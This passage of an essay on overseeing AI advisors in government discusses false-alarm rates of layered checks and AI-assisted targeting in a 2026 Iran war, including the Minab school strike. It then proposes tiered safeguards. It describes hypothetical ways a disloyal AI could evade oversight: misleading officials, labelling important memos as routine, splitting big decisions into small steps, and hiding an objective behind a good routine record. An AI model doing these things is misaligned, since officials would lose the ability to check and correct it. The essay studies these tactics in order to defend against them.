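Every check also flags some sound memos. Suppose each of the four wrongly flags 10% of them, again independently. Then 34% of sound memos will be flagged by at least one check. If the ministry produces 1,000 memos a year and ten are slanted, it will investigate about 350 and find slant in nine. At one working day each, the investigations will take more than a year and a half of one person's time, and officials who see 340 false alarms for nine real ones will be tempted to ignore every flag.

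Good advice can also arrive too late or never be used. *Types of Handoff to AIs* predicts that people in charge of AI programmes will mostly hand over trust too early and decisions too late, keeping a human in the loop long after that person has become little more than an obstacle. This prediction is tentative, and the paper concedes that waiting could make sense if an AI obeys orders but has somewhat different values.

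The war with Iran shows what happens when preparation becomes much faster. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 in the first month. They used Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven, with Anthropic's Claude, lets commanders list possible targets by type and rank them by importance, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

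According to an opinion piece from Rudaw, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that targeting a thousand sites in the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 analysts six months. In 2026, he said, one person did the equivalent in two weeks. If everyone worked ten hours a day without a day off, the time per target fell from at least 90 hours to about eight minutes. Palantir sells the system, so the comparison may be flattering, but eight minutes is not long enough for a person to check much.

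On the first day of the war, a missile hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Death counts range from 157, in a UN mission's report, to 182, in Iranian state media. The United States has not officially accepted responsibility, though the commander of US Central Command testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. American databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. The Decoder reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

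The extent to which AI was to blame for the deadly school strike in Minab, Iran, is disputed. In March, Semafor's sources blamed people (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators had blamed bad intelligence, outdated images and overuse of Maven, Palantir's AI system, according to *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, an article on the French site Developpez. In late October, the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry, and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) described AI's role as unresolved.

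The outdated record was a factual error, and nobody has suggested that Maven was pursuing an aim of its own. The case is still a warning about layered checks, because several reviewers who trust the same outdated database are likely to miss the same school. An official quoted by Egypt Independent described failures that went back years and "multiple layers of potential missteps".

The military could have used some of the time it saved for checking. But Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reported in July that Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, places the school strike in a series of American strikes on the wrong people, including one on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 in 2015. Careless targeting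 is older than Maven, but with a faster system the same carelessness can lead to many more deadly mistakes.

Acting faster can also increase the pressure to act fast. Noah Sylvia, an analyst quoted in RUSI's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), said that the faster tempo put commanders under more pressure to produce targets quickly. Yet nearly nine months after the war began, the United States had not won conclusively. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". This weakens the argument that whoever defers to AI fastest will win, at least where the hard part is choosing the right aim. The objection is weaker for tasks like missile defence, where a slow answer may be useless.

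After the strike, the military changed Maven to flag inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence and added more public information about civilian activity. The Decoder describes a similar automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps. These checks are promising because they don't rely only on the database that was wrong. Maven still can't correct that database, so a person has to act on the warning.

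### Matching protection to the decision

A ministry can't give every memo the same scrutiny, and the arithmetic suggests where to concentrate it. Suppose an honest AI gets 95% of decisions right and staff working without AI get 80% right. If every wrong decision does the same harm, using the AI is better unless there is more than about a 16% chance that it will mislead the official. Now suppose the AI would mislead the official only on a decision where the harm is 20 times that of an ordinary mistake. If q is the chance that it does so, the two options are equally good when

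(1 − q) × 0.05 + q × 20 = 0.20,

which gives q of about 0.75%, or 1 in 130. Nobody can estimate q precisely. But a ministry could be confident that it is below 16% for a memo about bus lanes without being confident that it is below 0.75% for one about replacing the AI.

Protection could then increase in steps, with each level adding to the one before:

| Decision | Example | Protection |
|---|---|---|
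| Easy to reverse | Summarising replies to a consultation | Staff check a few summaries at random |
| Expensive to reverse | Starting a grant programme | An opposing AI and a search log |
| Very hard to reverse | Extending a nuclear plant's life by ten years | A human estimate that predates the AI's advice, and a red team with its own sources |
| Any decision that affects the AI's power or the people who check it | Replacing the AI, or dismissing a critic of it | People decide without AI |

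The last row covers the disloyal advisor. A dismissal removes the person most likely to object to the AI's next recommendation, even though it looks like a minor staffing matter that the politician could reverse. Cutting a review team, giving the AI access to more files and cancelling a contract with its competitor have the same effect, so they belong in that row even when little money is involved.

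People should write the categories for sorting memos in advance. If the AI does the sorting, it can label an important memo as routine. It could also divide a large decision into small steps that each look easy to reverse, so someone should periodically review related decisions together.

People who stop using chatbots may still read AI-written material in staff memos, think-tank reports and letters from the public. To avoid it, they would need original records, site visits and conversations with those who know the facts. If a ministry reserved 50 decisions a year for work without AI, and each took two analysts two weeks, it would need about four or five full-time analysts. They would also need regular practice to keep their skills.

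Urgent decisions are the hardest to protect, because the time lost to a review may matter more than anything it finds. Some checks can be done in advance. For example, a military can recheck its list of planned targets every month and refuse to strike any with an old entry. An official can also choose a smaller step that is easier to undo, such as extending the nuclear plant's life by three years instead of ten. When something goes badly wrong, a rule can force a delay that nobody would choose under pressure. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) criticises the Pentagon for lacking a rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians.

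The categories should change as evidence about an AI accumulates. Redwood Research describes deferring to AIs on some tasks while people keep others, and wants humans to keep control of long-term questions about values, such as how the world should be governed. A ministry could likewise move tasks to the AI one at a time. But a good record on routine memos shouldn't be enough to move a decision out of the last row, because a hidden objective wouldn't show in those memos.
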